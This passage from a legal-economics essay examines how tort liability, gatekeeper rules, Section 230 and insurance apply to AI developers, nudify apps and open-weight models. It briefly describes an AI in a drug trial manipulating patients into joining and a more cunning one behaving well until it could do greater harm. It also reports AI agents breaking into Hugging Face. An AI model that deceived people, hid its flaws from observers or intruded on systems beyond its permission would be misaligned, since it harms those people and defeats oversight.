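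Che and Spier would let lenders rank ahead of victims only up to a fixed limit, with any further borrowing ranked behind victims' claims. In their model, this works better than always putting victims first or making lenders pay for the harm, because both rules raise the interest rate and leave the owner with less to lose.

Owners can also empty a company without borrowing. Van ’t Veld, Rausser and Simon (1997) point out in *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* that owners who might face a ruinous lawsuit have a strong incentive to pay themselves the profits as they come in. This undermines the earlier argument that a company short of money may take too much care, because its owners can take the money for themselves instead of spending it on precautions.

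The operators of a nudify app can easily keep little money in the business, since they can rent the servers and withdraw each month's takings. Honest start-ups may have almost as little without trying to avoid liability. Amir and colleagues describe AI legal-advice companies that can serve thousands of users cheaply and often include liability waivers in their terms of service. If one error cost 10,000 users $1,000 each, a company with $1 million could cover only a tenth of their losses, even if a court ignored the waiver.

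#### Moving the danger into a smaller company

A large company can pass its most dangerous work to a small one. In 1973 Allied Chemical contracted out production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a company owned and run by two former Allied employees. The plant contaminated its surroundings, and regulators fined Life Sciences $3.8 million. The company was then worth $32, according to Alberini and Austin (1999) in *Accidents Waiting to Happen*.

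Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) tested whether such arrangements were common. They ranked American industries by how often workers came into contact with proven or suspected carcinogens, then looked at how many small companies entered each industry between 1967 and 1980, when employers' potential liability rose sharply. Small companies entered the more hazardous industries at a markedly higher rate. Che and Spier report the result as a 20% increase in the number of small corporations. Ringleb and Wiggins attributed the increase to large companies closing risky operations and buying from small firms.

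Other causes could produce the same pattern. Van ’t Veld and colleagues show that small companies can win business in a hazardous industry even if no large company spins anything off, because they can charge less when they do not expect to pay for the worst accidents. The evidence from oil shipping is mixed. Companies that owned a single ship held 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. But Congress lifted most limits on oil-spill liability only in 1990, so that change cannot explain the whole rise. A 2002 study by Brooks, which Che and Spier cite, found that oil companies responded to higher liability by doing more of the work themselves.

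Liability can reduce harm even if some companies avoid it. Alberini and Austin compared chemical spills across American states between 1987 and 1995, as the number of states with strict liability for cleaning up hazardous waste rose from 27 to 40. After accounting for the fact that states with worse spills were more likely to adopt the rule, they found that strict liability made spills less severe. A later version of their paper, *Accidents Waiting to Happen*, suggests that small firms may have specialised in riskier processes, though the number of small firms had not necessarily grown.

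The best test of what happens when a parent company can avoid paying for harm its subsidiary caused comes from the Supreme Court case *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). It concerned who must clean up a toxic site when the subsidiary responsible is insolvent. Some federal appeals courts had made the parent pay if it controlled the subsidiary, or merely had the power to. The Supreme Court ruled that a parent is liable as an operator only if it ran the polluting plant itself. The ruling gave parents new protection in some parts of the country, while a similarly narrow rule already applied elsewhere.

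Akey and Appel's *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2020) used this difference to study the plants of 6,953 parent companies. It compared plants that had the same parent or used the same chemicals across the two sets of regions. In the five years after the ruling, plants in the newly protected regions released 5–9% more toxic waste onto land. Their production did not rise noticeably, but they made 15–17% fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and processes. The effects were concentrated in less solvent subsidiaries, whose parents had the most to gain from the ruling. Shares in the most exposed parents rose by about 1% around the time the Court heard the case.

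The Strategic Management Society's *New Study Suggests Major Chemical Corporations Hide Most Polluting Activities in Subsidiaries* reports that each extra layer of companies between parent and plant was associated with 39% more toxic emissions. This result is more striking than the previous one but is weaker evidence. Companies may put their dirtiest plants at the bottom of the structure, in which case the layers did not cause the pollution.

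An AI company could use the same structure by releasing a risky model through a subsidiary with few assets. The parent would still be liable for its own conduct, such as training the model carelessly, so it would be better protected if the subsidiary also did the training. The danger may be greater for AI than the 5–9% rise implies, because environmental inspectors also oversee chemical plants and most AI tools have no equivalent. Legislators could make parents pay when a subsidiary cannot, which is roughly the rule that some courts applied before 1998.

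### Developers that could do more harm than they are worth

Owners will usually pay a judgment to keep their company if it is worth more than the judgment. The threat of damages therefore stops growing once they reach roughly investors' valuation of the company, which can be far more than the cash it holds.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). A share sale in October 2025 valued OpenAI at $500 billion. Google's parent company, Alphabet, made a profit of about $100 billion in 2024. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) put Alphabet's market value in the low trillions. The table uses $500 billion for OpenAI and $2 trillion for Alphabet, though both values change quickly.

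| Harm | Most that OpenAI's owners could lose | Most that Alphabet's owners could lose |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| $100 billion | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $500 billion | $2 trillion |

A loss of $1 billion is about nine days of OpenAI's revenue. A loss of $100 billion is about a year's profit for Alphabet, but OpenAI would have to raise the money from investors. A $1 trillion accident would cost OpenAI's owners only $500 billion, because they can't lose more than the company is worth. A shutdown system that cut the damage from $1 trillion to $500 billion would therefore save the victims $500 billion and the owners nothing. The owners would also undervalue a precaution that made the accident less likely. Removing a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1 trillion in harm is worth $1 billion to society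 but $500 million to them.

The limit would probably be lower in practice, because the accident would frighten investors. If the accident cut OpenAI's value to $80 billion, the owners would do better to abandon the company than to pay $100 billion. Victims might then recover little. Trout notes that much of what such start-ups have is algorithms, reputation and employees' knowledge. California does not enforce agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor, so the engineers could leave at once.

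Trout asked whether frontier developers could survive a sudden liability of $20 billion, which he took to be the most that commercial insurers could cover. He thought that the largest technology companies could, that many start-ups could not, and that the survival of OpenAI and Anthropic would depend on whether they could raise more capital. He thought xAI was more likely to survive than most start-ups, partly because Elon Musk stood behind it. But courts cannot normally make a shareholder pay his company's debts, so Musk would have to choose to rescue xAI.

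The exercise changed Trout's mind. He had argued that lack of assets was the main flaw in developers' incentives, but he now thinks the race for market share matters at least as much. He doubts that Musk or Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, would act very differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion in cash. He is probably right about losses of that size, but the shortage of assets matters a great deal for a $1 trillion disaster.

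If an AI system killed one million people and courts valued each life at $5 million, the damages would be $5 trillion, more than the company could pay. A worse disaster could leave no working courts, and nobody could sue over human extinction. Trout (2024) notes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments could not pay for extinction either.

### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes a way to make developers pay for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI would come from disasters for which nobody could compensate the victims. If so, ordinary damages don't make developers account for most of the risk, even under strict liability.

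Weil also assumes that some smaller accidents will show that a developer risked a larger one. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial, cannot recruit enough patients honestly, and manipulates people into joining. Some suffer terrible side effects and sue. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted the system to deceive anyone. A more cunning system with the same flaw might have behaved well until it could do far more damage. Weil would have the court compensate the patients for their losses and add punitive damages for the catastrophe the defendant risked.

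*How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* explains that punitive awards should add up, over time, to roughly the harm that developers expect to cause. Whether developers can pay such awards depends on how many near misses occur. If 1,000 occurred for every catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of harm, courts could collect the whole $10 trillion by charging $10 billion for each near miss. If only ten occurred, each award would have to be $1 trillion. A developer that could pay at most $20 billion at a time would face the full cost of disasters up to $20 trillion in the first case, but only up to $200 billion in the second.

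This approach also works only if developers cannot prevent the near misses without reducing the larger danger. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil concedes that they might try, for example by training a model to avoid small, embarrassing deceptions without making it any more trustworthy. He would therefore reserve the largest awards for accidents that a developer could best prevent by reducing the catastrophic risk too.

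#### What courts would have to estimate

In the drug trial case, the judge or jury would have to estimate the likelihood and severity of a disaster that did not happen. Trout predicted in a 2024 paper that such estimates would be improvised and would vary widely from court to court. Developers might then learn little about which risks to reduce, and might decide that good lawyers were a safer investment than safety research. Weil agrees that courts would need better methods and asks AI safety researchers to develop them. He could add that courts now charge developers nothing for these risks, so even rough estimates may be an improvement.

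Courts' mistakes would not cancel out, though, even if awards were correct on average. Suppose the correct award is $10 billion, and courts award $1 billion half the time and $19 billion the other half. A company that can pay only $10 billion will pay $5.5 billion on average.

#### Constitutional limits

The US Constitution may not allow awards this large. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected $145 million in punitive damages for $1 million of harm. It said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. If the patients in the drug trial lost $5 million, they might get $45 million in punitive damages, less than 1% of the $10 billion needed in the example.

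The most helpful precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), in which the Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages for $19,000 of actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost the plaintiff millions. But the Court ruled in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that juries may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for injuring people outside the case, and most victims of an AI catastrophe would be such people. Trout thinks Weil's proposal would need a major change in doctrine across all of tort law. He proposes that the government instead charge developers a fee before they train a model.

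#### Disasters without a warning

A catastrophe might also come without warning, because a system capable enough to cause one may be capable enough to avoid smaller incidents that would reveal the danger. Weil accepts that punitive damages would then do little. He says governments might need to approve models before release, as they approve drugs.

A near miss also has to injure somebody who can sue. When OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the victim and the company running the agents were easy to identify, so a court could in principle have applied Weil's rule. If the agents had attacked only OpenAI's own computers, their behaviour might have been just as alarming, but no outsider would have had a claim.

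### Reputation, share prices and investors

A developer can lose money over an accident without paying a judgment, because customers may leave, its share price may fall, and investors may refuse to put in more. Trout criticises the standard model of the judgment-proof company for counting only its current assets, since owners also care about future profits. OpenAI's owners would lose the company's $500 billion value if an accident destroyed the business, even if no victim ever collected. But once an accident is bad enough to wipe out the company, a worse one would add nothing to this threat or to the threat of damages.

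A company's concern for its reputation protects its customers better than it protects strangers. Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies caught breaking environmental law lost market value, but only about as much as the legal penalties cost them. Investors apparently did not expect customers to punish a company for polluting a place where they didn't live. The operator of a nudify app has even less to fear from bad publicity, because stories about how easily the app makes fake nude images also advertise it.

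Well-known companies do respond to public anger. In January 2026, before any plaintiff had won a judgment, the platform X restricted the ability of the Grok chatbot it hosts to edit photographs to show real people in revealing clothes. But Indonesia and Malaysia had already blocked the chatbot and British regulators had opened an investigation, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to concern for reputation.

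Investors can push companies toward caution or toward risk. The 1% rise in share prices around *Bestfoods* suggests that investors notice when a company's liability shrinks, and presumably when it grows. But Akey and Appel also found that the extra pollution came mainly from companies whose executives earned more when the share price swung widely. Shares and options make up much of the pay at many AI start-ups, so their staff may also favour risk. Their investors also need rapid growth to justify the prices they paid. By Trout's figures, OpenAI's valuation in March 2025 was about 75 times its last annual revenue, and xAI's was about 800 times.

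A serious accident would also hurt rival developers, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 hurt the whole nuclear industry. Trout treats this as a collective action problem. A developer that delays a release bears all the cost itself, but if it goes ahead and the release goes wrong, its competitors would bear part of the damage to the industry's reputation.

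## Suing the company that supplied or hosted the tool

A victim who cannot find the wrongdoer, or cannot collect from him, may instead sue a company that took no part in the wrong but hosted his website, distributed his app or built the model inside it. That company is often easy to find and able to pay damages. Gatekeeper liability makes it pay because it could have prevented the harm.

In 2021 a California appeals court ruled that Amazon could be strictly liable for a defective hoverboard that an overseas seller had shipped directly to the buyer. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) quotes the judges' reason, which was that Amazon was "well situated to take cost-effective measures" against accidents. In 2019 a federal appeals court had reached the opposite result in another case because it found that Amazon was not the seller.

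### Why liability moves to a company that can pay

Many states dismiss a shop from the case if it only resold the defective product, unless the manufacturer is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. Some AI bills would similarly hold a deployer liable in place of a missing developer. Large companies are also legally responsible for some of their contractors and business partners. Van Loo (2020), in *The Revival of Respondeat Superior and Evolution of Gatekeeper Liability*, found that environmental, employment, consumer protection and discrimination law all require large companies to police third parties, despite the widespread belief that outsourcing removes liability.

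If a contractor can pay, it makes no difference how a regulator divides a penalty between the contractor and the company that hired it, because the two can shift the cost between them by contract. The division matters when the contractor can't pay. Suppose an accident brings a penalty of 100 and the contractor has only 10. If the regulator charges each of them half, the contractor pays 10 and the company pays 50, for a total of 60. If the regulator charges the company alone, it pays 100. *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers* (Pommey, 2026) concludes that the company should bear the whole penalty whenever the contractor might be unable to pay. The main exception is when the contractor is strong enough to dictate terms, because the full penalty can then lead to too much care.

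This model fits well when an AI company hires a small firm to run a risky tool. It fits much less well when a stranger builds an app on the company's AI model, because the company may have no contract it can use to demand care from him.

Not every company that could have helped should have to pay. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, set out four conditions for holding one liable:

1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers will deter it.
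2. The gatekeeper has too little reason of its own to stop it.
3. The gatekeeper can stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoer wants and whatever else the market offers him.
4. Legal rules can get the gatekeeper to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

Running a nudify app from abroad is serious misconduct that is rarely punished, and companies that earn fees from the app have little reason to cut it off. It is less clear that any single company could stop the app.

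| Company | What it can do | How the app's operator can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Developer that runs the model on its own servers | Refuse requests and close accounts | Switch to an open-weight model |
| Developer of an open-weight model | Filter training data and test the model before release | Download a copy and remove the safeguards |
| App store | Remove the app | Use a website or a messaging bot |
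| Hosting company | Take the site offline | Move to a host in another country |
| Payment company | Stop card payments | Take cryptocurrency and lose some customers |

An operator can usually replace one of these suppliers. ClothOff stayed available on the web and through Telegram after several large platforms banned it. Losing its host, card payments and advertising in the same month would hurt an operator much more, which is a reason to hold several kinds of company responsible instead of only the single best target.

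### How much a platform should pay

In Hua and Spier's model, a platform charges firms for access to its users and can spend money to find and remove harmful firms. These firms do more damage than their business is worth, but earn more from each user than safe firms do.

Suppose an app store carries 100 photo apps, 30 of which make fake nudes. A place in the store is worth $4,000 a month to an honest app's maker and $6,000 to a nudify app's maker, and each nudify app does $10,000 of harm a month. If the makers of nudify apps had to pay for that harm, they would lose $4,000 a month before fees and leave, and nobody would need to sue the store. Suppose instead that victims can't collect damages from any of them. The store charges each app $4,000 a month, the most that honest makers will pay, and collects $400,000. It has no reason to look for nudify apps, because each one it removed would cost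 it $4,000 a month in fees.

If the store had to pay for all $10,000 of the harm, it would lose $6,000 a month on each nudify app and would spend up to that much to find and remove one. Society gains only $4,000 from the removal, because the app is worth $6,000 to its maker, so the store would check too much. Hua and Spier conclude that the best level of liability can be lower than the harm. In this example, it is $8,000.

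That result depends on counting the nudify maker's income as a benefit to society. Legislators who gave it no weight would value each removal at $10,000, and the store would spend that much only if it owed at least $14,000. The case for limiting a platform's liability is strongest when the risky apps also do some good.

Liability can also drive harmful firms away by raising the price they pay. Suppose victims recover an average of $3,000 a month from each nudify maker, so that a place in the store is worth only $3,000 a month to the maker. A store that owes nothing will charge everyone $3,000, because the $300,000 it collects from 100 apps is more than the $280,000 it could get by charging the 70 honest makers $4,000. If the store must pay the other $7,000 of harm per nudify app, it keeps only $90,000 at the lower price. It will then charge $4,000, and the nudify makers will leave without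 anyone checking their apps.

#### Customers who can refuse

The victims in these examples cannot turn down the harmful app, but shoppers on a retail site can refuse to buy. If they fear dangerous goods, they will pay less, which gives the site its own reason to check its sellers. Hua and Spier find that a retail platform should generally pay less in damages than a social network. It should pay nothing if buyers bear all of the harm and can see how carefully it checks sellers.

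*Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?* (Zennyo, 2023) is less favourable to liability for retail platforms. In its model, making the platform pay weakens sellers' incentive to invest in safety, and is less likely to help consumers when the sellers cannot pay. But the benefits grow if the platform can spend money on screening out such sellers. Screening is important in both models, and is also one of Kraakman's conditions. A company that can't tell harmful customers from harmless ones will treat greater liability mainly as a cost of doing business.

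#### Filters that make mistakes

In Hua and Spier's basic model, the store never removes an honest app by accident, but real filters make mistakes. Suppose an AI company earns one cent from answering a request that is worth $1 to the user. There is a one in 10,000 chance that the user will abuse the answer and do $500 of harm, so the expected harm is five cents. If the company must pay for all misuse, it will refuse because the expected harm exceeds its earnings, and 95 cents of net value will be lost. A company that pays for no misuse will answer even when the chance of abuse is one in ten and the expected harm is $50.

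Negligence can give a better result than either. If courts weigh the expected harm against the benefit to the user, the company has to refuse only when the chance of abuse is above one in 500. Judges and juries will not measure harm and benefit exactly, but they can count benefits that never appear in the company's accounts.

Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, think lawmakers have worried too much about excessive caution. They argue that economics cannot justify shielding platforms broadly from liability, because platforms earn money from the activity of bad actors, many of those actors cannot pay, and much of the harm falls on people who do not use the platform. Automated monitoring has also made prevention cheaper. They concede that economists' formal models have so far neglected how platform liability affects innovation, the concern that has influenced legislators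 most.

### Legal obstacles in the United States

#### A duty to guard against other people's crimes

A negligence claim requires a duty of care, which can extend to other people's crimes. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* cites a 2008 Florida Supreme Court ruling that those who keep anthrax must guard against a thief who would use it to kill. But judges often find no duty in ordinary commerce. Car dealers, for example, do not have to check whether a customer has a driving licence.

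AI companies would like judges to compare them with car dealers. Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, has argued that liability should attach to particular applications, not the underlying models. Ramakrishnan calls it indefensible to say that developers owe nothing for misuse, but also rejects strict liability for it. For example, a novice might learn enough programming from a model to rob a cryptocurrency wallet. Hardly anyone would blame the developer, and a developer who had to pay might stop offering programming lessons. Ramakrishnan wants judges to dismiss many weak misuse claims early but still hold developers liable for negligence if they skipped reasonable safeguards.

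Negligence law also protects people against emotional injury only in narrow circumstances, which makes it harder for the victim of a fake nude to sue. Ramakrishnan suggests widening the duty of care when a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate tort if a person did it. An image generator that made a fake nude of a real woman and published it would seem to qualify. A hosting company that only stored the picture would not, so the victim would need a statute or another kind of claim against it.

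#### Causation and the user's own crime

The company will argue that the user caused the harm. Judges once treated someone else's deliberate crime as breaking the causal chain between a careless act and an injury. Under the modern rule, the crime is no excuse if the risk of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. A filter against fake nudes is meant to stop people from making them, so a company that left it out cannot easily avoid liability by blaming its users.

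The plaintiff must also show that the harm would not have happened without the tool. A skilled attacker who used a model to write malicious code might have succeeded without it. Courts sometimes relax this requirement when the carelessness is clear. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Judge Guido Calabresi reasoned that if an act is careless because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the carelessness caused it. If courts applied this reasoning to AI companies, they would weaken the defence that the harm would have happened anyway. That defence can otherwise remove much of the advantage negligence has over strict liability.

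#### Section 230

In 1995 a New York judge held the online service Prodigy responsible for an anonymous user's post, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. A service that did not moderate would have been less likely to be held liable. Congress responded the next year with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

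In April 1995, days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used AOL's message boards to advertise T-shirts joking about the attack and gave Kenneth Zeran's phone number as the contact. Zeran got an angry call about every two minutes. He never found out who had posted the ads, and in 1996, after Section 230 had become law, he sued AOL for being slow to remove them. A federal appeals court ruled in 1997 that Section 230 protected AOL even after Zeran had complained. The ruling left him with no claim against AOL, although the company could have paid damages and could easily have stopped the harm.

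*Who Moderates the Moderators*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, describes this near-complete immunity as a departure from the usual rule that intermediaries can be liable when they are the party able to prevent harm most cheaply. It proposes protecting only platforms that take reasonable steps against illegal content. Zittrain, however, sees some wisdom in American lawmakers' reluctance to force drastic changes on how the internet works, in *History of Online Gatekeeping*.

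Section 230 protects an AI company only if someone else provided the information. The definition of a provider includes anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating it. When Grok turns a photograph into a nude, the user supplies the photograph and the request, but xAI's model draws the body, so xAI appears to be at least partly responsible for creating the image. The two members of Congress who wrote the provision have said it does not cover generative AI output. xAI's best reply is that Grok is a neutral tool, like photo-editing software, and that only the user's request makes the picture unlawful. Courts have accepted similar arguments from websites whose features can serve lawful and unlawful purposes equally well.

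App stores and hosts have a stronger claim to protection because they distribute other people's software, but that protection may not cover payments. A federal judge in California ruled in 2022 that Section 230 protected Apple, Google and Facebook from claims over offering casino-style apps, but not from claims over processing players' payments. If other courts agree, a store that takes a share of a nudify app's subscriptions is more exposed to lawsuits than one that lists a free app.

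#### Helping the wrongdoer

A plaintiff can also argue that the company aided the wrong. The Supreme Court has made this harder three times in recent years. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed by an Islamic State gunman in an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Facebook and Google. They said the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to stop it. The justices unanimously ruled that providing a service to everyone and failing to remove some bad users does not amount to aiding a particular attack. In 2025, the Court relied on that reasoning to throw out Mexico's suit against American gun manufacturers over weapons that reached drug cartels.

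In *Cox v. Sony* (2026), music companies sued Cox, an internet provider, for continuing to serve customers after the companies had repeatedly told it that those customers were pirating songs. A jury awarded the companies $1 billion. An appeals court set that sum aside but left part of the verdict standing, and the Supreme Court then ruled for Cox. The Court held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to infringe, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. A plaintiff can show intent by proving that the provider encouraged infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

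*Cox* is a copyright case, but lawyers for hosts and app stores will surely cite it in other kinds of cases. It leaves operators of nudify apps exposed, because their service exists only to make fake nudes. General-purpose companies are much safer, even if they ignore complaints. A company may still face a claim if it is more closely involved with the harmful product. In 2025 a Florida judge let a mother's lawsuit over her teenage son's suicide proceed against the chatbot company Character.AI and against Google, which she accused of supplying technology for the chatbot while knowing of its dangers. Both companies agreed in January 2026 to settle her case and four related ones, so no appeals court will rule on the claim against Google.

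### Image tools in court

The lawsuits over xAI's Grok test whether a developer is liable for images that users ask its model to make. A group of women is suing xAI in federal court in California over sexual deepfakes of them. In July 2026 the judge refused xAI's request to make them reveal their names, because they had reasonable fears of threats and retaliation, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. The ruling did not decide whether xAI is liable, but it matters for deterrence because many victims would drop a claim rather than be publicly named. The writer Ashley St. Clair, who has a child with xAI's founder Elon Musk, filed her own suit in New York in January.

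xAI is an unusually good defendant for testing the law. It can pay, it ran the model itself, and it belonged to the same company as the platform where Grok posted the images. The women do not have to show that it helped somebody else make a picture if they can show that it made the picture. A victim of an app that runs a modified open-weight model on rented servers has none of these advantages.

California has made these suits easier for people depicted in sexual deepfakes. Since January 2026, AB 621 has let them sue companies that knowingly help others make or distribute the deepfakes, for up to $250,000 if the company acted with malice. The law presumes that a company is knowingly helping if it keeps serving a deepfake site for more than 30 days after receiving adequate evidence of what the site does. This reverses the result in *Cox* for one kind of harm, because a host that ignores complaints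 can no longer defend itself by saying that it merely knew about the misuse.

Companies will probably reply that Section 230 overrides AB 621 wherever the two conflict. That defence is strongest for hosts and weakest for companies that process payments or supply computing power, because those companies are not publishing anything. A rule based on notice also requires the victim to find out which companies serve the site, and those companies may be abroad.

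In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney sent cease-and-desist letters to the largest distributors, Apple and Google, about 13 nudify apps in their stores, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. A lawsuit may follow such letters. Two years earlier the same office had sued the operators of 16 nudify websites, some of them abroad. Apple and Google are easier to find than those operators and have more to lose, and removing an app costs them almost nothing.

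Minnesota has banned nudification technology, and xAI sued in federal court in July 2026 to block the law. Techdirt's *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) condemns the apps but argues that the ban is far too broad to survive. The state's earlier law against distributing private sexual images without consent survived in 2020 because it covered a narrow kind of speech that was very likely to cause harm and exempted harmless cases. The new law is not limited to images of children, which are already illegal. It is harder to write a narrow law against a tool than against distributing certain images, because the same feature can alter a photograph of a stranger or of the user.

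### Models that the developer no longer controls

A developer that runs its model on its own servers can watch for abuse, correct faults and close accounts, but it can do none of this once it publishes the model's weights. Ramakrishnan notes that anyone with modest technical skill can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, and that nobody has yet found a reliable way to prevent this. The developer may be well known and rich, but it can no longer control what people do with the model.

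The company did have control before it published the model. Before release, a developer can clean the training data, test what the model will produce after retraining, and give access to a small group first. In late 2022 Stability AI, the British company that releases the Stable Diffusion image models, filtered most nude pictures out of the training data for a new version, and many users complained that the model had become worse. Researchers at Stanford later identified more than 1,000 images of child sexual abuse in a public dataset that developers had used to train earlier image models. The suit that accuses SpaceXAI and Stability AI over sexual images of the plaintiffs as children may show how many of these precautions a court expects.

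Publishing a model's weights is irreversible, which is a good reason to demand more care from the developer beforehand. An exemption for open-weight models would also let a company that feared lawsuits over a model on its own servers escape them by giving the model away, leaving the public with a version that is harder to control.

On the other side, the developer of an open-weight model receives only a small part of the model's benefits. Outside researchers need the weights to study how a model works internally, small businesses can build on it cheaply, and defenders can use it to find weaknesses in their own software. Ramakrishnan argues that the benefit to defenders will grow as dangerous abilities spread, because attackers will have them anyway. Strict product liability might not apply to a developer that published a model without a commercial motive. Some publishers are university groups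 with no more money than the operator of a nudify app.

The harm that one release adds is also hard to measure. Suppose people make 100,000 fake nudes with a published model, and would have made 95,000 of them with a rival model if this one had stayed private. Publication added 5,000 images, but strict liability would hold the developer liable for all 100,000, twenty times as many. Yet if developers were liable only for the harm they added, ten developers that published equally good models could each truthfully say that its own release made little difference, and nobody would pay for the harm they caused together.

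The best compromise seems to be a negligence standard that judges the developer's conduct at the time of release. A court would ask whether the developer took the precautions available to it then, not whether it stopped misuse it had no way of seeing. The standard would have to be high for a model that could help someone attack a power grid. For an image model, it would require at least clean training data and a test of how easily a user can use the model to harm real people.

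### When suppliers stop selling

The best evidence on how liability affects a distant supplier comes from jaw implants. Vitek, a small Texas company, made them with Teflon bought from DuPont. Many of the implants broke down inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied about five cents' worth of material per implant. DuPont won almost every case, but over about ten years it spent more than $40 million on its defence, which is what it would have taken in from supplying 800 million implants.

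DuPont, Dow Chemical and Dow Corning responded by refusing or restricting sales of materials for many permanent implants. In *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (2022), Galasso and Luo compared patents on implants with patents on other medical devices before and after 1990. Implant patents fell by 36% relative to the others. Patents on the suppliers' own materials did not fall noticeably, so the decline was among their customers. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers of implant materials from most such suits, unless they had made or sold the implant itself or had failed to meet the buyer's specifications.

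DuPont had no say in how Vitek designed its implants, just as the developer of an open-weight model has no say in what people build with it. DuPont's experience also suggests that a rule allowing suppliers to win in the end may not keep them in the market, because winning can cost too much. Supplying implant material was a sideline for DuPont, worth five cents a unit. AI developers have more reason to stay, since selling access to their models is their main business. They would be more likely to drop particular customers, such as small companies offering medical or sexual health advice, than to leave the market.

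Patents are an imperfect measure of the loss, because some of the implants that nobody invented might have been as bad as Vitek's. Galasso and Luo also found an effect in the other direction in a 2017 study of medical devices, which Spier and Van Loo quote. High liability led doctors to adopt new technologies as a defence against lawsuits, and on average this extra demand outweighed the discouragement to inventors. Liability for AI misuse could likewise create a market for better filters and monitoring. Whether liability encourages or discourages innovation probably depends on whether the company that pays can reduce the risk.

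### Protection in exchange for certification

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, an AI policy analyst who later advised the White House, proposes that a government commission license several competing private bodies to write safety standards. A developer could choose one of these bodies, meet its standards and submit to a yearly audit. In return, victims could not sue the developer in tort for its customers' misuse of its models.

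The protection would not cover developers that were reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm that a model did on its own after escaping from a test. Ball suggests that legislators could also remove or weaken the protection for very large harms, such as property damage above $500 million. If the commission found a certifying body negligent, it could revoke the body's licence, and all of the body's clients would lose their protection.

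Ball compares AI companies to utilities. If a swindler cheats thousands of people by telephone, the victims cannot sue the phone company, and nobody would blame an electricity company for what a customer did with the power. The comparison works better for open-weight models than for models that a developer runs itself, because the developer's servers process every request, while an electricity company does not know what its customers are doing.

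Critics worry mainly about competition between certifiers. In the earlier examples, the strictly liable company does best by spending $2.30 million on care, which leaves $1 million of expected harm. If one certifier requires that much spending and another requires only $1 million, the company saves $1.30 million by choosing the laxer one, and expected harm rises to $3.68 million. The threat of losing its licence restrains the lax certifier, but only its future fees are at stake. One suggestion is for certifiers to put up capital that they would forfeit after a failure and that could help compensate victims. Another is to set the ceiling on protected harm well below $500 million and make developers insure against harm above it.

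The proposal would hurt victims most in the cases where gatekeeper liability is most useful. If a certified developer's customer is anonymous or has no money, the victim of a careless but not reckless developer would have no one to collect damages from. In return, the certifier might prevent harms that no lawsuit would have reached. That trade could be worthwhile for a model with thousands of legitimate uses and a demanding certifier, but not for a tool used mainly to make fake nude images of strangers. A sensible commission would refuse to let anyone certify such a tool.

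## Insurance, minimum assets and shared funds

Legislators can try to secure money for victims before anyone gets hurt. They can require businesses to hold a minimum amount of assets or insurance, known as a financial responsibility requirement, or make a whole industry pay into a fund for people harmed by wrongdoers who have vanished or gone bankrupt. Any of these measures can compensate victims, but they make businesses more careful only if dangerous businesses have to pay more than safe ones.

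### Why people with few assets buy too little insurance

Suppose a man with $30,000 has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm. Full insurance would cost him about $10,000 if the insurer charged only what it expected to pay out. Without insurance, he expects to lose only $3,000, because his victim cannot collect more than he has. Shavell, whose 1986 article uses the same assets and harm, points out that seven-tenths of the premium would pay for losses the man would not otherwise bear.

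Someone who cares only about average outcomes won't buy insurance if he has less than the harm he might cause. Shavell shows that someone who dislikes risk switches from no insurance to full insurance at a certain level of assets, once he has enough to protect. If his wellbeing rises with the square root of his wealth, a common assumption in economics, the switch in this example comes at about $53,000. A negligence rule weakens demand further, because a careful company needs insurance only against a court's mistakes.

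Customers sometimes pressure AI developers to buy insurance. Trout reports that developers can hardly sell to large businesses without general liability and cyber policies. But those customers want to protect themselves, and nobody makes a similar demand to protect third parties.

### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

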